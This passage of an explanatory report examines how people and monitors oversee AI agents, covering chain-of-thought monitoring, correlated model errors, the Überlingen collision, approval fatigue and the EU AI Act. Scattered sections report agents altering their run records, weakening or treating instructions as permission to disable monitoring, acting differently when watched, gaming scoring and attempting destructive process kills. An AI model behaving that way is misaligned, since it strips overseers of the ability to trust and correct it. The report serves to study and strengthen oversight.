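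The NTSB recommended that manufacturers of ship navigation systems analyse how each component could fail and what the crew would then see. A company could do the same for its reviewers by asking what would look different on a reviewer's screen if the agent misunderstood the task. If nothing would, the reviewer needs another source of evidence.

The overseer can sometimes check an agent's report against its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring this text as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. For example, an agent might write in its reasoning that it is going to skip a failing test, then leave this out of its final report. But the chain of thought also comes from the AI being overseen, and it helps only if the important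 reasoning appears there.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has tested whether this is still the case. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one advanced AI typically monitors another by reading its actions and reasoning. AISI had warned in May, in a report that drew on 25 expert interviews, that the foundations of oversight could erode. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) then tested unreleased models to track the properties that monitoring depends on. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

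One of the tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Solving a problem this way isn't deceptive, but it leaves a monitor no reasoning to read. Planning a long series of harmful actions may take much more reasoning than a 40-minute problem, and AISI still considers monitoring useful where misconduct needs long reasoning or is hard to hide. But AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

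Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being watched. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was present. A monitor's miss rate in testing may therefore not hold in ordinary use if the overseen AI behaves differently there. An altimeter, by contrast, gives the same reading whether or not the pilot looks at it, so an engineer can test it on the ground and rely on the result in flight.

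According to ifeng, OpenAI also reported that its agents had tried to alter the records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with that reasoning. Having both the reasoning and the records gave some protection if either was lost. A company that kept only the records might have known less about the attempts to change them.

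### Assistants that make the same mistakes

An assistant that reads the code directly may still repeat the agent's mistakes if the two models learned from similar data. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and sometimes on the output of other models.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. It found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

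These studies used older models and relied heavily on multiple-choice questions, which offer few wrong answers. Neither gives a value of r for code review. But their results make it unsafe to assume that r is zero, even if the assistant comes from a different company.

Even a moderate correlation could spoil the plan of adding a second monitor to reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, an independent second monitor left only about 40 false alarms in the overseer's queue. The formula applies to false alarms as well as misses. If each monitor flagged 2% of harmless actions and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, both would flag

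0.02 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 1.02%

of the 99,900 harmless actions, or about 1,020. The overseer would also receive about 93 real cases, so only about 1 flag in 12 would be real instead of more than two in three. The second monitor would still halve her queue, but she would spend most of her time on false alarms that had fooled both monitors.

### Assurances that nobody checks

A checker can also lose its independence by accepting another tool's output without checking it. Companies often give an AI code auditor the output of a static analyser, a program that looks for faults in code without running it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether AI auditors notice when this output is wrong.

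They used pairs of C or C++ functions, one with a security flaw and the other with the flaw repaired. Their analyser produced notes on each risky operation, such as reading from a list at a position an outsider could choose. In some trials, they replaced the correct notes on a flawed function with a false assurance that the missing safety check was there. In others, they added a false alarm to a repaired function. The auditor could refute either by reading the function. One false assurance was that line 12 checked a number, when that line only returned an error code.

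With true notes, deepseek-chat detected 75% of the flawed functions. With false assurances about the same operations, it detected 64%, seemingly because the assurances gave it a reason not to look for the missing check. False alarms raised the share of repaired functions that the model correctly cleared from 67% to 79%. Liu and Gao explain that a false alarm made the model look for the supposedly missing check, which it then found.

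Two of the other models in the first round were not misled by the false assurances. Both called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes, so false alarms could do little to increase that number. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards what it claimed, compared with true notes about the same operations. They fixed their hypothesis and analysis before testing seven more models. On average, false assurances moved verdicts towards their claim by 16 percentage points more than false alarms did. Detection of real flaws fell by 13 to 19 points in four of the seven models.

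Two models that received all of the true notes were only about 2 percentage points more accurate than without any notes, a difference that could easily be chance. A company that gave its auditor such notes would therefore gain little when the analyser was right and could lose a lot when it was wrong. How often that loss would occur depends on how often real analysers give false assurances, which the experiment didn't measure because the researchers wrote the false notes themselves. They also tested each function in isolation. All the models came from four Chinese companies and mostly ran without extended reasoning, so the strongest current models might check more carefully.

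Telling the model to treat assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 percentage points at first, but the gain did not replicate on new data. A more promising method checked each note against the code in a separate request, then showed the auditor which notes were false. On unseen functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant.

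The separate request probably helped because the model had to test only one narrow claim, not reach an overall verdict. A human reviewer could check an assistant's summary in a similar way. If the summary includes the claim that a change "adds no new network access", she can search the code for network calls before she judges the change as a whole. Reviewers naturally investigate reported problems, but a false claim of safety is more likely to get a harmful change approved.

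### Errors that survive training

Correlated errors can also come from training, not only from shared data and borrowed evidence. Developers have long trained language models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters reward the answers they think are good, so training discourages the errors they notice and leaves, or even rewards, the ones they miss.

Suppose an AI makes 100 serious errors on a set of tasks, and raters catch 70 of them. Training then removes 90% of the kind of errors that raters catch and 10% of the kind they miss. The AI now makes 34 errors on similar tasks, 7 of the first kind and 27 of the second. That is a large improvement, but a reviewer with the same blind spots as the raters would miss 79% of the remaining errors, up from 30% before training. If the raters had used an assistant, most of the remaining errors would be of the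 kind that both they and the assistant miss, so the same assistant would be little help in catching them later.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers within a few minutes, before and after the model was trained on human feedback. Training made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on a reading test and 18 on a programming test. People with more time, or the means to test answers thoroughly, might have caught more of the errors, and the models were much weaker than today's.

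More recent work suggests that the problem can also occur with an AI judge. In Kenton and colleagues' debate training, the critic learned to exploit the judge's bias towards length. After the researchers fixed this, the critic helped to keep the judge reliable, so a second source of criticism can slow the judge's loss of reliability. Automatic tests can have the same weakness. Training an agent to pass them does not discourage errors that they don't detect, and METR already has to look for runs in which agents gamed the scoring.

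A faulty altimeter may be hard to detect, but nobody adjusts aircraft instruments in this way, thousands of times, until pilots stop noticing their faults.

### What could replace a later diagnosis

Doctors often learn later whether a diagnosis was right. A broken bone that a radiologist missed keeps hurting, a biopsy shows whether a shadow was cancer, and breast-screening programmes count the cancers that appear between screening rounds. Researchers found out how badly the Epic Sepsis Model performed by comparing its alerts with what happened to the patients.

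This feedback has gaps, because doctors take biopsies mainly from people already suspected of having cancer, and a slow-growing cancer may never cause symptoms. But the disease usually develops independently of what the aid reported. A harmful code change by an AI might crash a program within an hour, or it might open a security hole that nobody finds for years. If an AI's analysis leads a company to cancel a project, nobody may ever learn whether it would have succeeded. An agent with broad access could also write the code, the tests and the report on any later failure, so the evidence for checking its work might not be independent of it.

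Running the code is the closest substitute for a later diagnosis, because the result depends on what the program does and not on how anyone describes it. But the test has to come from a source other than the agent that wrote the code. If an agent thinks a shop should apply discounts after tax, it will write code that does so and a test that expects it, and the test will pass. A person or a different AI could write the test from the original requirements before seeing the code. A different AI might still misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way, so it is worth having a person write at least the tests for the most serious failures.

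A reviewer can use logs to check whether an agent did what it claims to have done. If the agent reports that it ran the full set of tests, a record kept by the operating system can confirm which ones ran and when. The attempts to alter run records at OpenAI show why the agent should not be able to edit this log. The log of a long task may also be far too long to read. If the reviewer asks an AI to summarise it, she is again relying on a summary instead of the log itself. She can instead pick a few important claims and look them up in the log herself.

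Machine-checked proofs provide the strongest evidence, but about a narrower question. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so it makes no difference how persuasive the proof is or whether an AI wrote it. A reviewer could use one to establish, for example, that a program never reads outside its own memory, but that proof wouldn't reveal that the program sends customers' data to the wrong address. If an AI also translated the company's requirement into the formal statement to be proved, the reviewer has to check the translation, which is usually much less work than checking the program. However, much of what companies ask of AI, such as a judgment about which product to launch, has no formal statement to prove.

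In a blind re-review, a second person judges the work without seeing the first verdict, the assistant's rating or the summary. This method works for any kind of work, but it finds rare errors slowly. Of the 930 code changes that the assistant did not flag, 10 were harmful. Suppose the company re-reviews a random tenth of the 930. If the second reviewer catches 70% of harmful changes independently of the assistant, each of the 10 has a 7% chance of being found, and the company will find none of them about 48% of the time. If the second reviewer's misses correlate at 0.5 with the assistant's, she catches only about 24% of the harmful changes that it missed, and the company will find none about 78% of the time. Finding nothing in such a small sample is weak evidence that the other changes are safe, unless the company has also used seeded tests to measure what its reviewers miss.

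## Who has the last word when the human, the monitor and the AI disagree?

Independent checks are useful because they sometimes disagree, but when they do, people need to know which one to follow. In 2002, two aircraft collided after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instructions and the other followed its onboard collision-avoidance system.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft bound for Brussels were both at 36,000 feet, on crossing paths over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers. TCAS first warns a crew about nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an order such as "climb" or "descend". The two aircraft's computers coordinate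 so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other an order to descend.

Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radar data and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer. The times below come from its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
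| 43 | Controller tells the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb as the crew starts to descend | TCAS orders a descent, and the pilot obeys |
| 29 | Controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports the TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't notice the message |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duty on that flight pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot spoke up again when TCAS ordered a faster climb, but the aircraft kept descending, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died in the collision.

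The controller did not know about the TCAS orders, because the system did not send them to the ground. He saw the Tupolev start to descend, thought he had solved the problem and turned to another aircraft whose crew had called him twice.

Either the TCAS plan or the controller's plan would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. TCAS would have sent the Tupolev up and the Boeing down. The controller wanted the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed level. His instruction came too late to guarantee the required distance, but the Tupolev had lost about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so a Boeing still at 36,000 feet would have passed above it. The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller.

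The rules gave the Tupolev's crew reasons to follow either the controller or TCAS. Their airline's manual said that obeying controllers and keeping a lookout were the most important ways to avoid a collision, and that TCAS was an additional instrument. The same manual prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory, yet one of its tables listed the order to climb as a recommendation. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, left the choice to the pilot's best judgment. The BFU named the crew's descent against the advisory as an immediate cause of the accident, and the contradictory rules as a systemic cause.

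This was the opposite of automation bias, since the crew followed a person and ignored correct advice from a machine. The BFU assumes they would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The crew had no clear rule for which to follow, and may have followed the controller because his instruction came seven seconds earlier.

### A fixed order of priority

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller told them. By October 2003 ICAO had tightened its rules, according to Law (2003), who managed the collision-avoidance programme at EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation.

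Under ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services*, a pilot who receives a TCAS advisory must follow it immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The pilot must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority over the advisory. The pilot must tell the controller as soon as possible, deviate no more than necessary, and promptly return to the controller's instructions once the conflict is over. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* gives advisories the same priority in British regulations.

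A fixed order of priority suits this emergency because the crew has no time to discuss what to do. TCAS is designed for a pilot who reacts within five seconds. It also has better data than the controller, whose radar, FlightGlobal reports, updates more slowly and less accurately, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The controller's screen in Zurich could not have shown the Boeing's descent until 16 seconds after the advisory. Most importantly, TCAS can coordinate both aircraft, while a controller who doesn't know about an advisory may send one crew into the path of the other. Obeying a false alarm also does little harm, since it usually means a brief change of height.

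But pilots often fail to follow the rule. Drozdowski and Michalski's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA* reports that, in a year of European radar data, pilots followed only 38% of advisories and ignored or flew against 58%. These figures probably make pilots look worse than they are, because compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory than at first. An aircraft that is climbing fast when TCAS orders a descent can't reverse direction in a few seconds, even if the pilot responds immediately.

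Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, added a method that allows for reaction time and the limits on an aircraft's acceleration, and still found that pilots had not correctly followed a substantial number of the 1,176 advisories examined. When pilots did follow them, the aircraft passed farther apart. The study did not look into why pilots disobeyed. In most encounters, only one of the two aircraft received an advisory, so few of these pilots risked an exact repeat of Überlingen. But Learmount describes a near miss with the same pattern, in which one pilot ignored an advisory to descend and climbed as the controller had instructed, while the other followed an advisory to climb. The aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre apart horizontally.

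A written priority therefore needs support from training and equipment. Airbus, for example, offers an autopilot function that helps crews to follow advisories.

An AI monitor would seldom deserve the same automatic priority. It may have no better information than the reviewer, and monitors from different companies don't coordinate their decisions. An agent might also trigger a monitor on purpose to stop somebody else's work. However, most AI work can pause, unlike a plane in flight. A company can therefore let either the human or the monitor stop the work, and restrict who may restart it, without deciding in advance which of them is usually right.

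### Authority in name only

In medicine, by contrast, the decision aid usually advises and the doctor has the formal authority to decide. But targets, lack of time or fear of blame can make this authority hard to use.

In a 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth, an American insurer, the plaintiffs allege that the company used a program called nH Predict to forecast how long patients would need care after leaving hospital, and that it disciplined employees who departed from the forecasts. UnitedHealth says the program is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

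Liability can have a similar effect even without a target. Suppose a doctor thinks an aid's recommendation is wrong with probability q, and that a mistake either way would harm the patient equally. The patient is better off if she overrides the aid whenever q is above 50%. But suppose that she expects four times as much blame for wrongly overriding the aid as for wrongly following it. Overriding is then better for her only when

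q × 1 > (1 − q) × 4

which means when q is above 80%. If she is 70% sure that the aid is wrong, she has a reason to follow it anyway. Teaching her about automation bias won't change this, because she already distrusts the advice. The incentive could also run the other way if a court blamed doctors more for following a bad recommendation, and some would then reject good ones.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists several flawed assumptions about oversight. One is that human operators have the authority to decide. One of its examples is the algorithm that Ofqual, an exams regulator, used in 2020 to adjust students' grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group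 had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Nominal authority and automation bias look the same from outside, because people rarely override the machine in either case. A company could distinguish them by asking reviewers to record what they think before the decision takes effect. If reviewers privately disagree with the assistant much more often than they override it, the problem is probably their incentives or their lack of power.

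### Approving a coding agent's commands

Coding agents often give the last word to the user. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but people can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger.

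Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through its classifier, an automated monitor that blocks any agent action it rates as too risky.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
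| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

(The 137 and the 110 are worked out from the other figures.)

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where the company most needed them. If either could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. This is the problem of correlated errors again, although the testers caught only six of the commands that the classifier missed, too few to measure the correlation precisely.

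People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But they were working on code that wasn't theirs, and might have been more careful with their own. Anthropic, which sells the product, also doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones.

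Anthropic made the classifier the default on most of its paid plans in August 2026. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. The classifier never approves some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. The user still has the last word on these, but to use it she has to deliberately leave the mode or run the command herself.

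Returning to manual approval has a weakness, because if an agent keeps trying something dangerous, a person will eventually have to judge the request. The people in the experiment were much worse than the classifier at recognising danger. A user who rarely sees a prompt may look at it more carefully, particularly if it includes the reason the classifier flagged the action. The experiment didn't test this, because its testers saw prompts throughout the session.

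*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests that approval may also mean little because a prompt like "allow this action?" doesn't show people what authority they are lending. Permission to run a script, for example, might include permission to do anything the script can do with the user's password. The paper recommends reserving prompts for consequential actions, but describes the right number of prompts as an unsolved problem. Too many lead people to approve mechanically, while with too few, a prompt may come only after an irreversible step.

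An agent can also misjudge what it has permission to do. In October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had read routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their work. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to remove whatever is slowing a job down, and it switches off a slow monitor. The engineer never thought about the monitor, so no person decided to turn it off. A general instruction should therefore never count as permission to change monitoring, and the agent should not have the technical ability to do it. In November, OpenAI followed with reviews before release and a system for halting its models' work. Staff still need to know who may order a halt and who may end one.

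### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that a consent screen at the start of a task would not satisfy the requirement, because an overseer must be able to stop an agent mid-task.

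Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the provider has this duty although the bias occurs in the workplace of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider doesn't control the overseer's workload or whether her manager punishes overrides. The duty would also be hard to enforce, since a court often can't know what an unbiased overseer would have decided.

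Awareness doesn't seem to help much either, since Skitka's students and the DeepMind raters followed wrong advice despite being warned.

Beyond awareness, Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But an organisation could grant this authority in writing and still discourage people from using it. A regulator would learn more from records of how often overseers overrode the system, what happened to them afterwards and how long they had for each decision.

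Article 14 also applies only to high-risk AI systems, which the European Commission estimated would make up 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market. These are used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. An agent that writes code for an ordinary software company would probably not count as high-risk. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date when its rules would start to apply to most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

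An overseer without real power can still be blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an overseer a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

The Zurich controller's case shows how easily this could happen. He gave the fatal instruction, but he was working alone at two screens because his managers had tolerated night shifts with one active controller for years. Maintenance had disabled, without telling him, a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't reach him by telephone. The BFU listed the late instruction among the immediate causes, but it also named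 the management's failures.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that users carry almost the whole burden of overseeing AI agents and lack the means to do it well. If a user approves a harmful command after 50 safe ones, an investigator who looks only at the record of her approval will miss that the safe commands made her likely to approve the next one.

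### Deciding before the disagreement

The reviewer with 1,000 code changes needs to know what happens when she and her assistant disagree, and the engineer on call needs to know whether she may restart an agent that a monitor has halted overnight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that humans make decisions at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. The table below applies this to the software company, with illustrative time limits.

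| Disagreement | Default | Who may override it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant flags a change, but the reviewer thinks it is harmless | The change stays out of the company's code | A second reviewer who has not seen the first verdict | Two working days, then the head of security decides |
| Reviewer objects to a change that the assistant did not flag | The change stays out | The head of security, after reading the objection | Two working days, then the change lapses |
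| Monitor halts an agent, but the engineer on call suspects a false alarm | The agent stays paused | The engineer, if the company can undo the action; otherwise the head of security | 30 minutes, then the next person on call takes over |
| A person stops an agent, but the monitor has found nothing wrong | The agent stops at once | The person who stopped it, or the head of security | None |
| Two monitors disagree about an action | The agent pauses if the action is irreversible; otherwise it continues | The engineer on call | 30 minutes for a pause; otherwise a review the same day |
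| Agent treats an instruction as permission to change its monitoring | The monitoring stays on | Two named people outside the project, in writing | One day, then the request lapses |

A missed review deadline never counts as approval, because otherwise an overloaded reviewer would approve changes just by falling behind. The agent can explain why it disagrees, but it can't override anything.

Under the first row, a second reviewer would read only the 25 of the 70 flagged changes discussed earlier that the first reviewer wanted to approve. Of these, 20 are harmless and 5 are harmful. If she judges them independently but no more accurately than the first reviewer, she will approve about 13 of the harmless changes and fewer than one of the harmful ones. The company would then reject about 17 harmless changes instead of 10. In practice, some of the five harmful changes would probably mislead her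 too, so the benefit would be smaller.

The table only covers disagreements, so it doesn't help with the 10 harmful changes that the assistant missed unless somebody else objects to them.

Under ICAO's rules for TCAS, pilots deviate no more than necessary, which suggests that a monitor should halt only the dangerous action or the affected job and leave unrelated work running. ICAO also ranks automatic warnings about the ground above those from TCAS. A company with several monitors could similarly let one that detects stolen passwords overrule one that only checks whether the agent is on schedule.

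### What stopping costs

Stopping by default is cheap only if false alarms are rare or people resolve them quickly. The monitor in the earlier example raised 95 real flags and 1,998 false ones. If every flag halts an agent, the company pays for about 21 false halts for each harmful action it catches. Halting is worthwhile when

95 × L > 1,998 × c

where L is the average loss from a harmful action and c is the cost of a false halt. If a false halt costs $100 in lost work and staff time, the average harmful action must cost more than about $2,100. If the person who reviews the halts dismisses a fifth of the real cases, the threshold rises to about $2,600.

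Preventing the deletion of a customer database would easily justify halting an agent, but preventing a badly formatted file would not. The company can therefore halt irreversible actions and let agents finish reversible ones for somebody to review later. A tenfold cut in false alarms would also lower the threshold for halting from $2,100 to about $210.

A broad halt can be much more disruptive. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI paused many research workloads in 2026 after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The pause covered work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI then restored a more limited way to run code and assessed workloads individually before resuming them. The stricter security requirements added significant costs and delays to its research.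 Preparing the restricted setup in advance might have avoided some of the delay, though a company can't prepare for every incident.

Stopping isn't always the safe choice either. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. The classifier blocked the commands. The safe default here was to leave the programs running. Freezing an agent halfway through moving a database could also leave the database unusable. For such tasks, a stop command has to bring the system to a safe state that engineers have chosen and tested beforehand, for example by restoring the old database.

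False halts also create pressure to remove the halt. Anthropic reports that permission fatigue at Gusto, a payroll software company, had been pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks. Managers can unintentionally add to this pressure if they count late releases but not harmful actions prevented, because the engineer on call will then be blamed for leaving an agent paused and rarely get credit for it. That gives the engineer the same reason to restart the agent as the doctor had to follow an aid she distrusted.

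## Which cases should a human judge when the AI is usually more accurate?

Giving a person the final say improves decisions only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. When the AI is more accurate than the person, her changes often make decisions worse, so it is reasonable to ask whether a person should judge those cases at all.

### The case for leaving people out

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the people or the AI alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone where people were more accurate than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was more accurate.

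Two experiments in the review used AIs that scored 73% by themselves. In the first, people identifying fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. In the second, people identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI.

Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ask why, apart from legal and ethical reasons, a person should be involved at all if she would do best by always following the AI. Removing her would free her time for cases where she is more useful. It would also avoid falsely reassuring others, since her approval suggests that somebody checked the work even if she added nothing.

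However, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output in more than 95% of the systems in the review. The review is therefore strong evidence against that one arrangement. Only three experiments assigned some parts of a task to people and others to the AI in advance. These combinations did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but the difference could easily be chance.

The experiments also gave people little opportunity to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the review. The typical study had about 30 trials in a single session, and only 10 of the papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answers. With this feedback, the human and AI together did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, compared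 with 0.17 worse without it. The difference is uncertain, and none of the studies tested the same task with and without feedback. Even if feedback helps, a software reviewer may never learn which of the changes she approved were harmful, so the results without feedback probably fit her situation better.

### Why a better AI did not help radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) examined what goes wrong when experts combine an AI's opinion with their own. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

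The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when the AI was unsure.

The researchers explain this with a model of how the radiologists updated their beliefs. The model uses odds, meaning the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

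log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds before)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the AI gives that estimate to patients with the condition than to patients without it. A perfect reasoner would have b = d = 1 and would adjust the likelihood ratio for evidence she had already seen, so that she didn't count it twice.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.87. The model of the radiologists' judgments also fitted best on the assumption that they treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading.

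Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and thinks there is a 50% chance that this patient has it, while the AI says 30%. The AI's estimate is higher than the 10% average, so by itself it is evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. With a weight of 0.26, that evidence multiplies her odds by about 1.4 and raises her estimate to 59%. But if the AI was responding to the same shadow and found it less suspicious than she did, its estimate should have made her less sure.

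In the model, a person can give an AI too little weight in general and still make a mistake by following it. The model may also apply to code review, where a reviewer could count an agent's explanation and an assistant's low risk rating as two separate reasons to approve a change, even if the rating relied on the explanation.

Experts can also trust themselves too much. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring discussed a second experiment, in which fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. When the AI's confidence was very high, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone. Moehring attributes this mainly to their overconfidence in their own information. He suggests training people to combine evidence better, or building AIs that focus on information people don't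 already have.

Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate whether, given the AI's estimate, each case should go to the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who could see that estimate. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. For one common finding, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100. If it costs far more, radiologists should judge about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. Dividing the cases this way could reduce the harm from errors and still save about $5 per patient compared with having radiologists judge every case.

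The researchers did not test this division in a working hospital, where a radiologist who knew she received only the difficult cases might read them differently. They also caution that the result may not hold for generative AI, the kind of system that writes and reviews code.

### What average accuracy leaves out

A person who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful if she makes different mistakes. In the deception tests used by Xu and colleagues, people were good at spotting social manipulation and warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. The radiologists were more accurate when they read a patient's clinical history, which the AI had no access to. But these differences help only if somebody can tell in advance which cases need a person, and Xu's method of sorting cases barely improved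 on the AI alone.

Someone also has to decide which errors matter most. Decisions in Agarwal's experiment imply that a typical radiologist considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed condition. Greater accuracy can't establish whether this ratio is right, because that depends on how people value an early diagnosis and how much they mind unnecessary tests. This is a good argument for having people set the ratio, but a weaker one for having them judge every case. A hospital could choose the ratio once and let an AI apply it. It would still need people for cases it did not anticipate when choosing the ratio, and the AI might not recognise those cases.

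Average accuracy is also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters. Suppose an AI judges 999 of 1,000 code changes correctly and a reviewer judges 950 correctly. The reviewer is the safer choice if all her mistakes are needless rejections and the AI's one mistake is approving a change that deletes the company's customer records.

A short record without disasters doesn't rule them out. If a company has seen none in n cases, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. After 1,000 cases without a disaster, the rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a disaster.

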